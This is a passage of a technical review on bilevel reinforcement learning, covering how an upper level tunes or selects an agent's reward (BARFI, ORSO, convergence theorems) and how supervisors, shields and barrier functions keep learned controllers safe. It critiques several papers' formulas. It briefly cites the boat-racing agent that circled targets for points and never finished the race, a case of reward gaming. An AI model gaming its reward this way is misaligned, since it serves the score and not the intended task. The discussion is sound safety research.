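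### Blending a designer's hints with the task reward

Gupta and colleagues used implicit differentiation for a common practical problem. Designers often have an idea of how an agent should do a task and add an auxiliary reward for it, but the idea may be wrong. The inner reward in Gupta and colleagues' method, BARFI, is a blend:

r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r_p(s, a) + φ₃(s) r_aux(s, a)

The primary reward r_p defines the task and is also the outer criterion. The auxiliary reward r_aux is the designer's hint, and φ₁ is a free term that can add anything useful the other two lack. If the hint leads to policies that do badly on r_p, the upper level can shrink the hint's weight, φ₃, to zero or make it negative.

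Many blends may lead to the same final policy, including one that ignores the hint. To favour blends that teach quickly, the upper level also sets the learner's discount factor, and its objective penalises high values. A learner with a low discount factor gives little weight to later rewards, so it can only do well if the reward for a good action comes almost immediately.

The blend can also correct for faults in the learning algorithm. Popular policy-gradient methods leave out a discount that should apply to updates from later steps, which can lead them to worse policies. Gupta and colleagues prove that there is always an inner reward and a discount factor that make the faulty update equal to the correct one. This is the target of 1.25 again, although the proof does not show that the upper level will find such a reward. They also show that potential-based shaping does not correct this fault,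 because it leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, and that it can make individual updates noisier.

They tested BARFI on two small control problems. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and the hint rewarded actions that matched either a good policy or a bad one. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the hint rewarded either the right rocking movements or simply high speed. The scores on the primary reward were:

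| Inner reward | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned blend (BARFI) | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hint simply added | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hint used as a potential | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Learning the blend lowered the CartPole score by about 2% when the hint was good, but it let the agent succeed with a bad hint that otherwise caused complete failure.

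The last row is not a fair test of shaping, because the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers potentials that depend only on the state, and these hints also depend on the action. Adding up the shaping terms now leaves minus the hint for the action the agent has just chosen. A bonus for good actions therefore becomes a penalty, which would explain why the potential did badly in CartPole with the good hint and perfectly with the bad one.

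In a third experiment, with a simulated running robot, the hint was a penalty for effort. All the methods learned when the penalty was its usual size. When Gupta and colleagues made it four times as large, only BARFI and a variant that differentiates through the whole series of updates made progress. They don't recommend the variant because its computing time and memory use grow with every update.

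BARFI's upper level estimates dJ/dθ from the agent's attempts, so if none of them earns any primary reward, the estimate is zero and φ doesn't change. During an initial warm-up period, the agent learns from the plain sum of the two rewards, so a bad enough hint could keep the agent from ever reaching the goal.

### What the convergence theorems promise

Classical theorems about bilevel optimisation assume that the lower level's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Recent general-purpose methods such as *SGHA* (2026) still rely on this assumption because it guarantees that the lower level has a single solution and that the outer score changes smoothly with φ. Reinforcement learning problems do not satisfy it, so an early theorem for two-level reinforcement learning, by Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, instead assumes a related condition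 that researchers have proved only in a weaker form.

*Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require the lower-level problem to be convex. The lower level maximises reward plus τ times the entropy of the agent's choices, a common modification that keeps an agent exploring. The optimal policy then gives every action a nonzero probability, proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value. This is called a Boltzmann policy.

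With τ = 0.5, and leaving out the option to wait, the delivery robot behaves like this:

| Rescue penalty in the inner reward | Chance of taking the road | Firm's score per trip | Gain from one more unit of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.002% | 8.50 | under 0.000001 |
| 0 | 27% | 8.63 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 50% | 8.75 | 0.0125 |
| 20 | 73% | 8.87 | 0.0098 |
| 60 | 99.3% | 9.00 | 0.0003 |
| 120 | 99.998% | 9.00 | under 0.000001 |

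The sudden switch at 10 is now a gradual change, so the upper level can follow the gradient to improve its choice. Giving the robot the firm's true penalty of 20 is again not the best choice, because the robot's built-in randomness makes it cross the lawn on 27% of its trips.

Yang and colleagues show how to calculate the slope without H. If V is the value of a state, including the entropy bonus, then log π = (Q − V)/τ for every action, and therefore

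d(log π)/dφ = (dQ/dφ − dV/dφ)/τ.

The derivative of a value is the discounted sum of the derivatives of the rewards along the way, and the agent can estimate this sum from experience by treating the derivatives as rewards. For the robot, one more unit of penalty lowers the value of the lawn by 0.05 and does not change the value of the road. At a penalty of 20, the value of the depot falls by 27% of 0.05, or 0.0134. The logarithm of the road's probability therefore rises by 0.0134/0.5 ≈ 0.027, which raises the probability itself by about two percentage points and the firm's score by 0.0098, as in the table.

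Convexity is unnecessary here because only one set of state values is consistent, and it changes smoothly with the rewards. This holds because recalculating all the values from the current estimates multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time. The theorem does require finitely many states and actions, and rewards that are bounded and smooth in φ.

In its model-free form, the theorem bounds the average squared gradient of the outer score over K upper-level steps by C/K plus a term proportional to the error that the lower level leaves in each round. Halving the typical gradient therefore takes about four times as many steps. If the agent must estimate everything from samples, the number of samples needed to reduce the average squared gradient to ε grows roughly as ε^−3.5.

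A small gradient means only that small changes to the reward no longer help the upper level, and the reward itself may still be bad. In the table, the gradient is equally tiny at a penalty of 120, where the robot is almost perfect, and at −100, where the robot receives inner reward for getting stuck and crosses the lawn on almost every trip. The theorem also holds for an upper level that starts near −100 and stays there.

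Guaranteeing the global optimum requires an extra assumption, such as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under this condition, the squared gradient is at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the current score and the best possible score, so the gradient can be zero only where the score is the best possible. The robot's outer score violates the condition because at −100 the slope is almost zero while the score is still half a point below the best.

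Work since then has mainly reduced the number of samples and extended the theorems to neural networks. Gaur and colleagues brought the exponent down to 3 in 2025 with a penalty method, but assumed the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for the outer objective. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, dropped that condition and reached an exponent of 2. Their paper compares the results, and the last column follows from the exponents:

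| Result | Samples for error ε (ignoring logarithms) | States and actions | Extra samples for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | ε^−3.5 | finite | about 3,200 times as many |
| Gaur and colleagues | ε^−3 | continuous | 1,000 times as many |
| Saxena and colleagues | ε^−2 | continuous | 100 times as many |

The theorem of Saxena and colleagues also covers policies that can't represent the ideal Boltzmann policy exactly, as is normal for a bounded agent. Their estimate of the upper gradient then contains an error that depends on how far the closest available policy is from the ideal one. Only a richer class of policies removes this error, however many samples are used. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) surveys further results from 2025, including penalty methods that provably approach stationary points of the original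 two-level problem. Nearly all this work places no constraints on the lower-level policy. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that the theorems have not been shown to hold when the policy must satisfy constraints.

Yang and colleagues also tested their method in settings the theorem doesn't cover, using deep networks on three Atari games and three simulated walking or running robots. The upper level learned a reward from comparisons between pairs of the agent's attempts, and the experimenters scored the agents by the true reward, which was not available to the agents during training. Averaged over five runs per task, the method scored highest of the four preference-based methods on five of the six tasks, though its lead was often smaller than the spread between runs. An agent trained directly on the true reward did better than the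 method on five of the six tasks, and scored about 50% higher on one of the robots.

On the game BeamRider, the two-level method produced a better player than an older method that fits the reward to the comparisons separately from training the policy (8,460 points on average, against 6,125). Yet its learned reward predicted only about 54% of preferences correctly, close to chance, while the older method's predicted about 85%. Yang and colleagues think that the second part of their gradient pushes the reward toward better policies, even if it then matches the comparisons less well. Whatever the cause, a reward that trains an agent well can be a poor record of what people prefer.

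### Choosing from a finite list

The upper level can't use gradients if the candidate reward functions are separate pieces of code, or if it can only run the learner and see the score. ORSO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, suits such cases. It has a fixed budget of environment steps, which might allow only five full training runs when there are 16 candidates.

Their preferred selection rule is regret balancing, in a version that Dann and colleagues developed. Regret here means the shortfall on the task reward from the best possible policy. For each candidate i, the program keeps the number of rounds nᵢ it has trained, its average score, and a guess dᵢ at how fast its regret builds up, on the assumption that total regret after nᵢ rounds is about dᵢ√nᵢ. All the guesses start at the same small value. Each round then goes as follows:

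1. Pick the candidate with the smallest dᵢ√nᵢ, the one that seems to have lost least so far.
2. Train its policy a little further on its own inner reward.
3. Score the policy on the task reward and update the candidate's average.
4. Test the guess dᵢ. If the average score plus dᵢ/√nᵢ is still below the average of some other candidate, allowing for chance in both, then dᵢ was too low, and the program doubles it.

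Suppose candidates A and B both have a guess of 4, and the margins for chance are small enough to ignore. A has averaged 6 points over 16 rounds, so if its guess were right, the best possible score would be about 6 + 4/√16 = 7. B has averaged 8, so A's guess must be wrong. The program doubles it to 8, which raises A's estimated loss from 16 to 32. It then trains B until B's estimated loss, 4√n, also reaches 32, which takes 64 rounds in total. After that it tries A again, so weak candidates still get a chance, but less and less often.

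Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret of every candidate in the list is at most

6d\*√(n\* + 1) + 5c√((n\* + 1) ln(K ln T/δ)),

where K is the number of candidates, T the number of rounds, c a constant, n\* the number of rounds the best candidate received, and d\* its true rate of regret. In other words, no candidate can waste much more of the budget than the best one lost while it was still learning.

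The bound is useful only if the list contains a good candidate. Suppose that even the best one levels off half a point short of the optimum. After n rounds, its total regret is about 0.5n, so d\* is about 0.5√n, and the first term of the bound is about 3n. Because the bound then grows in proportion to n, it no longer guarantees that the average loss shrinks, even if the program finds the best reward on the list.

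A second assumption excludes some of the cases that make selection difficult. The best candidate's total score must be at least as high as every other candidate's when each has been used for the same number of rounds, from the first round onwards, and its average score must keep rising. This excludes a reward that starts slowly and overtakes the others later, although Zhang and colleagues use such a pair of rewards to explain why greedy selection fails. For slow-starting rewards like this, the only bound is the earlier one from Dann and colleagues, which grows with the square of the best candidate's worst regret rate over all rounds.

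Other selection methods need different information in advance. *Online Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Lee, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) requires a known regret bound for each candidate algorithm, and at least one bound must be true. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) replaces the known bounds with a correct prior, meaning the true probabilities of the environments the agent might face. Its average regret over T rounds with M candidates is of order d\*M√T + √(MT), ignoring logarithms. That theorem covers only bandit problems, in which actions have no lasting effects on the environment, and nobody has extended it to choosing rewards for an agent in an environment whose state changes.

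### Candidates written by a language model

To build ORSO's list of candidates, Zhang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 a short piece of code describing what the agent could observe and asked it to write reward functions in Python. The program discarded any code that didn't run and asked for more. Because a batch might contain no good reward, the program also asked for new batches based on how the earlier ones had done. This makes the assumption that the list contains a good candidate more likely to hold, but the regret bound applies only to a fixed list.

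They tested the method on six simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to turning an object in a robotic hand, with PPO as the lower level. They compared it with human-written rewards, with the task reward alone, and with a naive strategy that trains each candidate to the end, as the earlier system Eureka did. The lists had 4, 8 or 16 candidates, and the budgets equaled 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

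ORSO matched or beat the human-written rewards on average over these settings. With the largest budget, its task reward was 56% higher than the naive strategy's. The researchers estimate that ORSO on one graphics processor matched the human-written rewards about as quickly as the naive strategy did on up to eight. These comparisons slightly favour the human-written rewards, because PPO's hyperparameters had been tuned for them.

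Most of the gain came just from dividing the budget among candidates. Even simple rules, such as training the current leader most of the time and a random candidate otherwise, did much better than the naive strategy. Regret balancing did best on average, most clearly with long lists of candidates. When Zhang and colleagues gave the program 48 or 96 candidates for a four-legged walker, regret balancing consistently found an effective reward. Greedier rules depended more on luck and on average did not beat the human-written reward, while rules that explored more widely left too little time to train the winner.

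The procedure needs a task reward that a program can compute, such as the distance the walker has covered. No such formula exists for a quality like a "nice" gait. Zhang and colleagues suggest learning the task reward from people's preferences in such cases. The outer criterion would then also be a learned reward, with errors of its own.

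## How can a supervising layer revise a controller's reward to keep it safe?

In ORSO and BARFI, the upper level changes a reward to raise a score. A supervising program may also have to change the reward of a machine that is already running, because conditions have changed and its behaviour is no longer safe. Mustafa, Mazouchi and colleagues (2021) designed such a supervisor in *Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy*, with a self-driving car as their example. The lower level learns a controller (a policy for steering or accelerating) for a given reward, without considering the safety rules. The upper level monitors the rules and revises the reward when the car is about to break one, whereas a safety filter would override individual actions. They call the upper level metacognitive because it monitors another learning process. The paper appeared in the *International Journal of Adaptive Control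 and Signal Processing* in September 2021, but the formulas discussed here are from the preprint.

### Why a safe reward can stop being safe

Control engineers usually minimise a cost, which amounts to maximising a reward with the opposite sign. In this design the cost at each moment is

(x − x_ref)ᵀQ(x − x_ref) + uᵀRu

Here x is the car's state, x_ref is the setpoint (the state it should reach and hold), and u is the control, such as the steering angle. Q and R are diagonal weight matrices, so the cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations from the setpoint plus a weighted penalty for using the controls. The adjustable part of the reward, φ, consists of Q, R and x_ref.

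Mustafa and colleagues argue that no single φ works on every road. Suppose a car with a speed setpoint of 16 m/s comes to a bend with a radius of 50 metres. Its tyres can hold it in the bend at up to √(μ × 9.81 × 50) m/s, where μ is the coefficient of friction. This limit is about 20 m/s on a dry road (μ = 0.8) and about 12 m/s on a slippery one (μ = 0.3). On the slippery road, no choice of weights lets the car both keep to its setpoint and stay on the road.

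A designer could write a rule in advance that lowers the setpoint on slippery roads, but Mustafa and colleagues argue that designers can't foresee every circumstance, because models contain errors, environments change in unknown ways and operators intervene. They also argue that an infeasible setpoint makes the cost of any safe policy unbounded, but the cost they define discounts the future, so it can stay finite. If the car stays 4 m/s below its setpoint forever and the weight on speed is 10, the cost is 160 per second, which totals 1,600 at a discount rate of 0.1 per second. For the same reason, a finite total cost doesn't prove that the car ever reaches its setpoint, contrary to their first lemma. An infeasible setpoint is still a practical problem, because a lower level that ignores the edge of the road will try to take the bend at 16 m/s.

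### One set of records, many controllers

To compare values of φ, the supervisor needs the controller that each one would produce. Training each controller on the road would be slow and dangerous, so the lower level reuses recorded data. The car first drives under a fixed controller with random noise added to its controls. The recorded motion depends on the car and the road but not on the reward, so the same data can be used for every φ. For each new φ, the lower level scores the recorded drive, fits a value function and an improved controller by least squares, and repeats the fit until the estimates stop changing.

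Mustafa and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that this procedure converges to the optimal controller for every φ in a set specified by the designer. The theorem requires that the controller used to record the data keep the car stable, and that there be at least as many samples as unknown coefficients. For a car with four state variables, a quadratic value function of the deviations has 10 coefficients and a linear controller has 4, so at least 14 samples are needed.

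The drive also has to be varied, because a car that drives straight along the middle of its lane could produce a thousand nearly identical samples that leave the coefficients undetermined. The proof shows only that each fit has a single solution. To show that the repeated fits converge, it relies on an earlier algorithm by Jiang and Jiang, which is for linear systems.

Records from a dry road also apply only to dry roads. When road conditions change, the car has to collect new records, with random noise added to its steering, before the supervisor can work out what effect a different reward would have.

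### Safety rules with margins

Mustafa and colleagues write the safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Each statement is true or false, and it also has a margin, a number that is positive when the statement is true and shows how comfortably it holds:

| Statement | Margin |
|---|---|
| The car is within 1 m of the lane's centre | 1 minus its distance from the centre |
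| Not A | Minus the margin of A |
| A and B | The smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | The larger of the two margins |
| Always A, during some period | The smallest margin of A in that period |
| Eventually A, within some period | The largest margin of A in that period |

If the car is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 m from the centre at three successive moments, "always within 1 m" has a margin of 0.3 m, because the car is never more than 0.7 m away. "Eventually within 0.3 m" has a margin of 0.1 m, because the car is 0.2 m away at the first moment.

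The supervisor also checks a liveness rule, which requires the car to come close to its setpoint within an expected settling time. Without it, a parked car would count as safe. Mustafa and colleagues suggest that such a rule could have helped in OpenAI's boat-racing demonstration, where an agent kept circling the same targets for points and never finished the race. The rule is an "eventually" rule, but the formulas that use it omit the "eventually" and require the car to be close to its setpoint at every moment.

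The overall margin is the smallest of the individual margins. A minimum is awkward to differentiate, so Mustafa and colleagues replace it with a smooth function that is supposed never to exceed it and always to have the same sign. As printed, the function is −Σ log(exp(−margin)). The logarithm cancels the exponential, which leaves the plain sum of the margins. The usual smooth minimum puts the sum inside the logarithm, −log Σ exp(−margin). Neither always has the right sign:

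| Two margins | True overall margin | Formula as printed | Usual smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.19 |
| 2 and −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.05 |

The printed formula is dangerous because a large margin on one rule can hide a violation of another. The usual form never exceeds the true margin, so it can't miss a violation, but it can raise a false alarm because with n rules it can be up to log n too low. Multiplying the margins by 10 before applying the formula and dividing the result by 10 reduces the maximum error for two rules from 0.69 to 0.07, and changes the value in the middle row to 0.43. Small positive margins can still produce a negative result.

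### Deciding when to intervene

A margin describes one moment, and the supervisor needs a warning about what lies ahead. It uses a "fitness function", which adds up a penalty for thin margins over the whole future drive:

f = ∫ e^(−a(τ−t)) × 2 log(1 + 1/margin) dτ

Lower fitness is better, despite the name. With a = 1, a drive with a constant margin of 0.5 has a fitness of 2.2, and one with a constant margin of 0.1 has a fitness of 4.8. Mustafa and colleagues intend any violation to make the fitness infinite, but the term they add to do this is the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined.

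The program learns the fitness function from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty at every point. It relates the fitness now to the fitness T seconds later. The fitness now should equal the penalty collected in between plus e^(−aT) times the later fitness, but the printed equation omits e^(−aT). If the margin stays at 0.5, the fitness is the same a second later, so the printed equation gives a penalty of zero for that second, when the actual penalty is 1.39.

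With the factor restored, the same equation gives a surprise signal, which is the predicted fitness now, minus the discounted prediction for later, minus the penalty the car actually received. The signal stays near zero while the car behaves as the model predicts. If the margin drops to 0.1 for a second while the model still predicts 0.5, the penalty is 3.03 instead of 1.39, and the signal is −1.64. Mustafa and colleagues average the signal over a short period and compare it with a positive threshold. A change for the worse like this one makes the signal negative, so it would never reach that threshold unless the test used the signal's absolute value.

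To avoid needless revisions, the supervisor also compares the newly learned fitness function with a library of functions it regards as safe, some taken directly from the rules and others from earlier circumstances. It measures the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. The supervisor is meant to intervene only if the surprise is large and the new function is far from everything in the library. The condition is printed backwards, so as written the supervisor intervenes unless both are true. Distance from a safe example is only a rough indication of danger. A function that makes a car keep wider margins than any in the library does is also far from all of them, while a function could be close to a safe one overall and still miss a violation in one rare state.

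### Searching near the old reward

Once it intervenes, the supervisor looks for the φ closest to the old one that brings the divergence D(φ) back under a limit L. Mustafa and colleagues combine the two aims in a survival score,

‖φ − φ_old‖ + log(1 + 1/(L − D(φ))).

This is a cost, so lower is better, but their search procedure maximizes a score and requires it to stay above a floor, so the sign has to be reversed. There is also a problem when D exceeds L. If φ is inside the limit by 2, the second term is log 1.5 = 0.41, but if φ breaks the limit by 2, the term is log 0.5 = −0.69, which is a lower cost. A working program has to treat such cases as infinitely bad. They will occur, because the supervisor intervenes only when the old φ is over the limit.

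The search method is safe Bayesian optimisation, which Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used in 2016 to tune the controllers of quadrotors. It works like this, with higher scores now better:

1. Start from a φ known to be safe and measure its score.
2. Use a Gaussian process to predict the score of every other φ, with a range of β standard deviations on either side.
3. Count a φ as safe if the bottom of its range is above the floor.
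4. Among the safe ones, pick out those that might be the best and those whose measurement might show that others are safe too. Try the one with the widest range, then go back to step 2.

With a floor of 0 and β = 2, the program may try a candidate with a predicted score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, because its range, 1 to 5, stays above the floor. It may not yet try one with a predicted score of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, because its range goes down to −1.

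The method's safety guarantee depends on a known bound on how quickly the score can change with φ. Suppose a weight of 12 gives a score 2 above the floor, and the program assumes the score can change by at most 0.5 per unit of weight. It then counts every weight from 8 to 16 as safe. But if the score can actually change by 2 per unit, a weight just above 13 may be unsafe. Mustafa and colleagues specify the factor β but give no such bound, and they don't argue that one holds for their survival score.

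The guarantee also requires starting from a φ that is safe on the new road. The old φ has just become unsafe, so the designer has to supply another, perhaps one with a very low speed, without knowing what the new road will be.

How much this matters depends on whether the car tries out the candidates, and Mustafa and colleagues give two answers. They say in one remark that each evaluation requires an experiment running the candidate controller. In another, they say that the program uses data from a single varied drive to work out what any candidate would do, so it can evaluate even unsafe candidates without danger. The second approach would remove the need for a safe starting point, but it relies on a result by Willems and colleagues for linear systems.

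### The assumption behind the guarantee

According to Theorem 1 of Mustafa and colleagues, some controller can keep all the rules from some set of starting states if and only if the fitness function is bounded over some set. The proof needs the smooth margin to have the right sign, so it fails with either formula. It also conflates this controller with the one the fitness function describes, which is optimal for φ and ignores the rules. A gentler controller might keep the rules from a state where the optimal one breaks them, so an infinite fitness there doesn't show that safety is impossible.

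A repaired version would establish that the fitness function identifies a safe controller, but it would still assume that the supervisor has a safe reward to find. Mustafa and colleagues assume that in every circumstance, the designer's set contains a φ whose optimal controller is feasible, meaning that it stabilises the car, keeps the cost finite, and obeys all the rules from some set of starting states. If the designer allowed only speed setpoints of 14 m/s or more, this assumption would fail in the slippery bend, and the supervisor would have no safe reward to find.

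Even if the assumption holds, the car may not be safe. With a setpoint of 12 m/s, a car that enters the slippery bend at 12 m/s stays on the road, but one that enters at 16 m/s and only then detects the ice may already be outside the set of starting states from which the new controller is safe. Neither theorem limits how long the supervisor takes to notice the change, record a new drive and finish its search, and at 16 m/s the car travels 16 metres during each second of that delay.

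Because the setpoint is part of φ, the supervisor can also satisfy the liveness rule by changing what the rule requires. For example, if a car can't go faster than 5 m/s, the supervisor can make it meet the rule by lowering its setpoint to 5 m/s. Only the term ‖φ − φ_old‖ discourages this.

### The lane change

Mustafa and colleagues simulated a 1,300 kg car changing lanes at 16 m/s. Four variables describe its state: lateral position, heading, slip angle and rate of turn. The lateral setpoint is 1 m for the first four seconds and 3 m after that, and the safety rule is that the car is always less than 1 m from the setpoint. In two of the three runs, the car's dynamics also change at four seconds:

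| Dynamics | Diagonal of Q | R | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2 | Changes lane |
| Changed at 4 s | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2 | Wavers and leaves the lane |
| Changed at 4 s | 96.11, 1.2, 1, 1.5 | 1 | Changes lane without a violation |

Only the ratios between the weights affect the controller's behaviour. The revision raised the weight on lateral position from 5 times the weight on steering effort to 96 times, and lowered the other three from 5 times to between 1 and 1.5 times. The new controller therefore steers much harder to reach the correct lateral position. ‖φ − φ_old‖ is a poor measure of how far a revision departs from the old behaviour, because doubling all the old weights moves φ by 20 units without changing the driving.

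The reported success can't be correct for the rule as written. The car has to be between 0 and 2 m before four seconds and between 2 and 4 m afterwards, excluding the end points. These ranges don't overlap, and a car can't jump from one to the other. If the car is at 1 m when the setpoint moves to 3 m, it is 2 m from the setpoint and only 1 m is allowed, so its margin is 1 − 2 = −1. Every controller breaks the rule at that instant, on any road, so no choice of weights is feasible with this setpoint. The rule would make sense if the setpoint moved gradually, or if the car only had to stay between 0 and 4 m throughout.

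Even with a sensible rule, the comparison would be hard to interpret. For a linear car with positive weights and no discounting, a controller that is optimal for the new dynamics always brings the car back to its setpoint eventually, though it may overshoot first. Mustafa and colleagues leave it unclear whether they retrained the fixed-weight controller after the change. If they didn't, some of the improvement may come from retraining rather than the new weights. They also don't report how the new weights perform on the unchanged car. If those weights also work there, the designer could have used them from the start, without a supervisor.

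The simulation also doesn't reproduce the slippery road that motivates the design, because the tyre stiffness stays the same. Instead, it changes terms that depend on speed, and the list of parameters omits the size of that change. The printed formula for the change doesn't model a change in speed correctly either. Going from 16 to 20 m/s should lower the coefficient that damps the slip angle from 8.75 to 7 per second, but the formula raises it to 43.75.

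### Other supervisors, and a case for leaving the reward alone

Three of the researchers, Mazouchi, Nageshrao and Modares, extended the idea in *Conflict-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their new supervisor acts less often than the controller and uses a record of past revisions to predict how the lower level will respond to the next one. It can change the safety boundaries as well as the performance weights when the two conflict. They claim guarantees of safety and performance across a variety of circumstances, but movable boundaries make a safety guarantee harder to interpret. If the limit is raised from 1 m to 1.5 m, a car 1.2 m from the centre of its lane goes from 0.2 m outside the limit to 0.3 m inside it without moving. Such a guarantee protects other drivers only if there is also an outer boundary that the supervisor can't change.

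*Equipping With Cognition* (Yang, Feng and Yu, 2026) tests a similar supervisor in simulated traffic. When a survival score falls, safe Bayesian optimisation adjusts the reward within a limited range, and the agent continues without retraining. In the densest traffic, its success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's, and it reduced collisions by 2.8% and lane departures by 1.1%. This is better evidence of practical value than a single lane change, but an average improvement across simulated drives doesn't guarantee that the car always obeys a rule.

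A supervisor can also control the learning process without changing the reward. In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026), the upper level uses signs of how stable the learning is to maintain a measure of trust, which determines whether learning should continue. This could protect a good controller from bad updates. In the slippery bend, though, pausing learning would leave the car with a controller that is already unsafe.

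Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, derive a fixed reward from a ranked list of requirements, with safety first, reaching the target second and comfort third. In their example, a cart has to carry a balanced pole to a target, but an obstacle hangs over the track at a height where an upright pole would hit it. The cart has to let the pole lean to pass underneath. The reward doesn't need to be revised for this case, because it already ranks safety above comfort.

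Likewise, on the slippery bend, a car that stays as close to 16 m/s as it can while staying on the road will slow to 12 m/s by itself once it has accurate information about how slippery the road is. Mustafa and colleagues have to lower the setpoint because their lower level doesn't account for the rules. They divided the work this way because learning an optimal controller under safety constraints is hard when the dynamics are unknown.

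Berducci and Grosu check each new policy before the agent uses it. Their algorithm estimates how the new policy would perform using data from the old one, and accepts the new policy only if it meets the safety threshold with high confidence. If the road has changed since the car collected the data, the estimate no longer justifies that confidence.

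## Can safety be guaranteed whatever reward the agent adopts?

The supervisor in Mustafa and colleagues' system has to find a new safe reward whenever conditions change, because the lower level ignores the safety rules. An engineer can instead leave safety out of the reward and put it in a constraint that the upper level cannot revise. The constraint then applies whatever reward the upper level chooses. How much protection this gives depends on whether the constraint limits every action or only an average over many runs.

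### Limits on average cost

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a second signal, c, to the ordinary one. In the notation of Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, the agent has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≥ 0.

Negative values of c represent harm, and positive values represent a safety margin. A policy is feasible if it meets the limit. Adopting a new reward r can change which feasible policy is best, but not which policies are feasible.

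However, the limit applies only to an average. Ni and Kamgarpour's agent practises on many versions of a task in simulation, then has to learn a new version in the real world using only feasible policies. It starts with a cautious policy and gradually mixes in a bolder one, picking one of the two at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. Suppose the cautious policy has a constraint value of +1 and the bold one −4. A mixture that picks the bold policy 20% of the time averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so it is feasible, but in one run out of five the agent follows the bold policy, which breaks the limit.

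Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses in the real task satisfies the safety constraints, provided that a single policy satisfies them with a margin in every version of the task. They also prove that no method can achieve this with far fewer samples in the worst case. But individual runs can still go badly under this guarantee. Discounting weakens it further, since with γ = 0.9 a harm on step 20 counts only 12% as much as the same harm at the start.

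For this reason Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, reject limits on expected cost and require the agent to obey the rule in every state it visits.

### Filters that correct each action

A filter between the agent and the world can enforce a rule at every step. The agent requests an action, and the filter either passes it on or replaces it with a safe one. If there are finitely many states and actions, the filter can be a table, called a shield, that lists the actions permitted in each state. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields into reinforcement learning in 2018. A shield for the delivery robot could forbid "cross the lawn". Deleting the rescue penalty from its reward would still make the robot prefer the lawn, but the shield would prevent it from going there.

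For continuous motion, engineers often use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows h to fall only in proportion to its current value:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose a vehicle at position x drives at speed u towards a wall at x = 1. The gap is h = 1 − x, and it shrinks at speed u. With α = 1 the rule becomes u ≤ 1 − x. If the agent requests a speed of 2 at x = 0.9, the filter reduces it to 0.1.

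To prove that the vehicle never hits the wall, multiply the gap by eᵗ. The derivative of eᵗh is eᵗ(dh/dt + h), which the rule keeps at zero or above, so eᵗh never falls. Therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)e⁻ᵗ > 0.

The proof uses only the rule and the way speed changes the gap, so it holds for any reward, policy or learning algorithm. An agent that is rewarded for crashing and always requests full speed would still have a gap of 0.037 after one second and 0.005 after three.

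The proof depends on the model of the motion. If a slope adds 0.05 to whatever speed the filter allows, the vehicle hits the wall after 1.1 seconds. Some errors are harmless. For example, a vehicle that always goes 50% faster than commanded still never reaches the wall. The filter must also act often enough. If it sets the speed only once every two seconds, a vehicle going 0.1 covers 0.2 before the next correction, twice its distance from the wall. Real vehicles also can't change speed instantly. One moving at 2 when the filter takes over at x = 0.9 would have to brake at 20 units per second squared to stop in time.

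A designer who knows a bound on the error can allow for it, for example by subtracting 0.05 from the permitted speed. Close to the wall, the vehicle then has to reverse against the slope.

### Planning with a learned cost

Model predictive control puts the constraint inside the planner. At each step the program uses a model f to plan N steps ahead:

minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + γℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + γᴺV(x_N), where x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) and every x_k and u_k stays within its limits

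A model predictive controller carries out the first action of its plan and then plans again. In 2020 Gros and Zanon proposed using reinforcement learning to adjust the cost ℓ and the final cost V. Learning then changes how the controller ranks plans, while the optimiser still applies the limits.

This is the optimal reward problem for a planner, and Gros and Zanon showed that the right cost can make up for a wrong model completely. Let Q\*(x, u) be the true long-run cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards, and let V\*(x) be its lowest value over all actions. Choose

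ℓ(x, u) = Q\*(x, u) − γV\*(f(x, u)),

with V\* as the final cost. When we add up the costs along a plan, most of the V\* terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and the total is

Q\*(x₀, u₀) + γ[Q\*(x₁, u₁) − V\*(x₁)] + γ²[Q\*(x₂, u₂) − V\*(x₂)] + …

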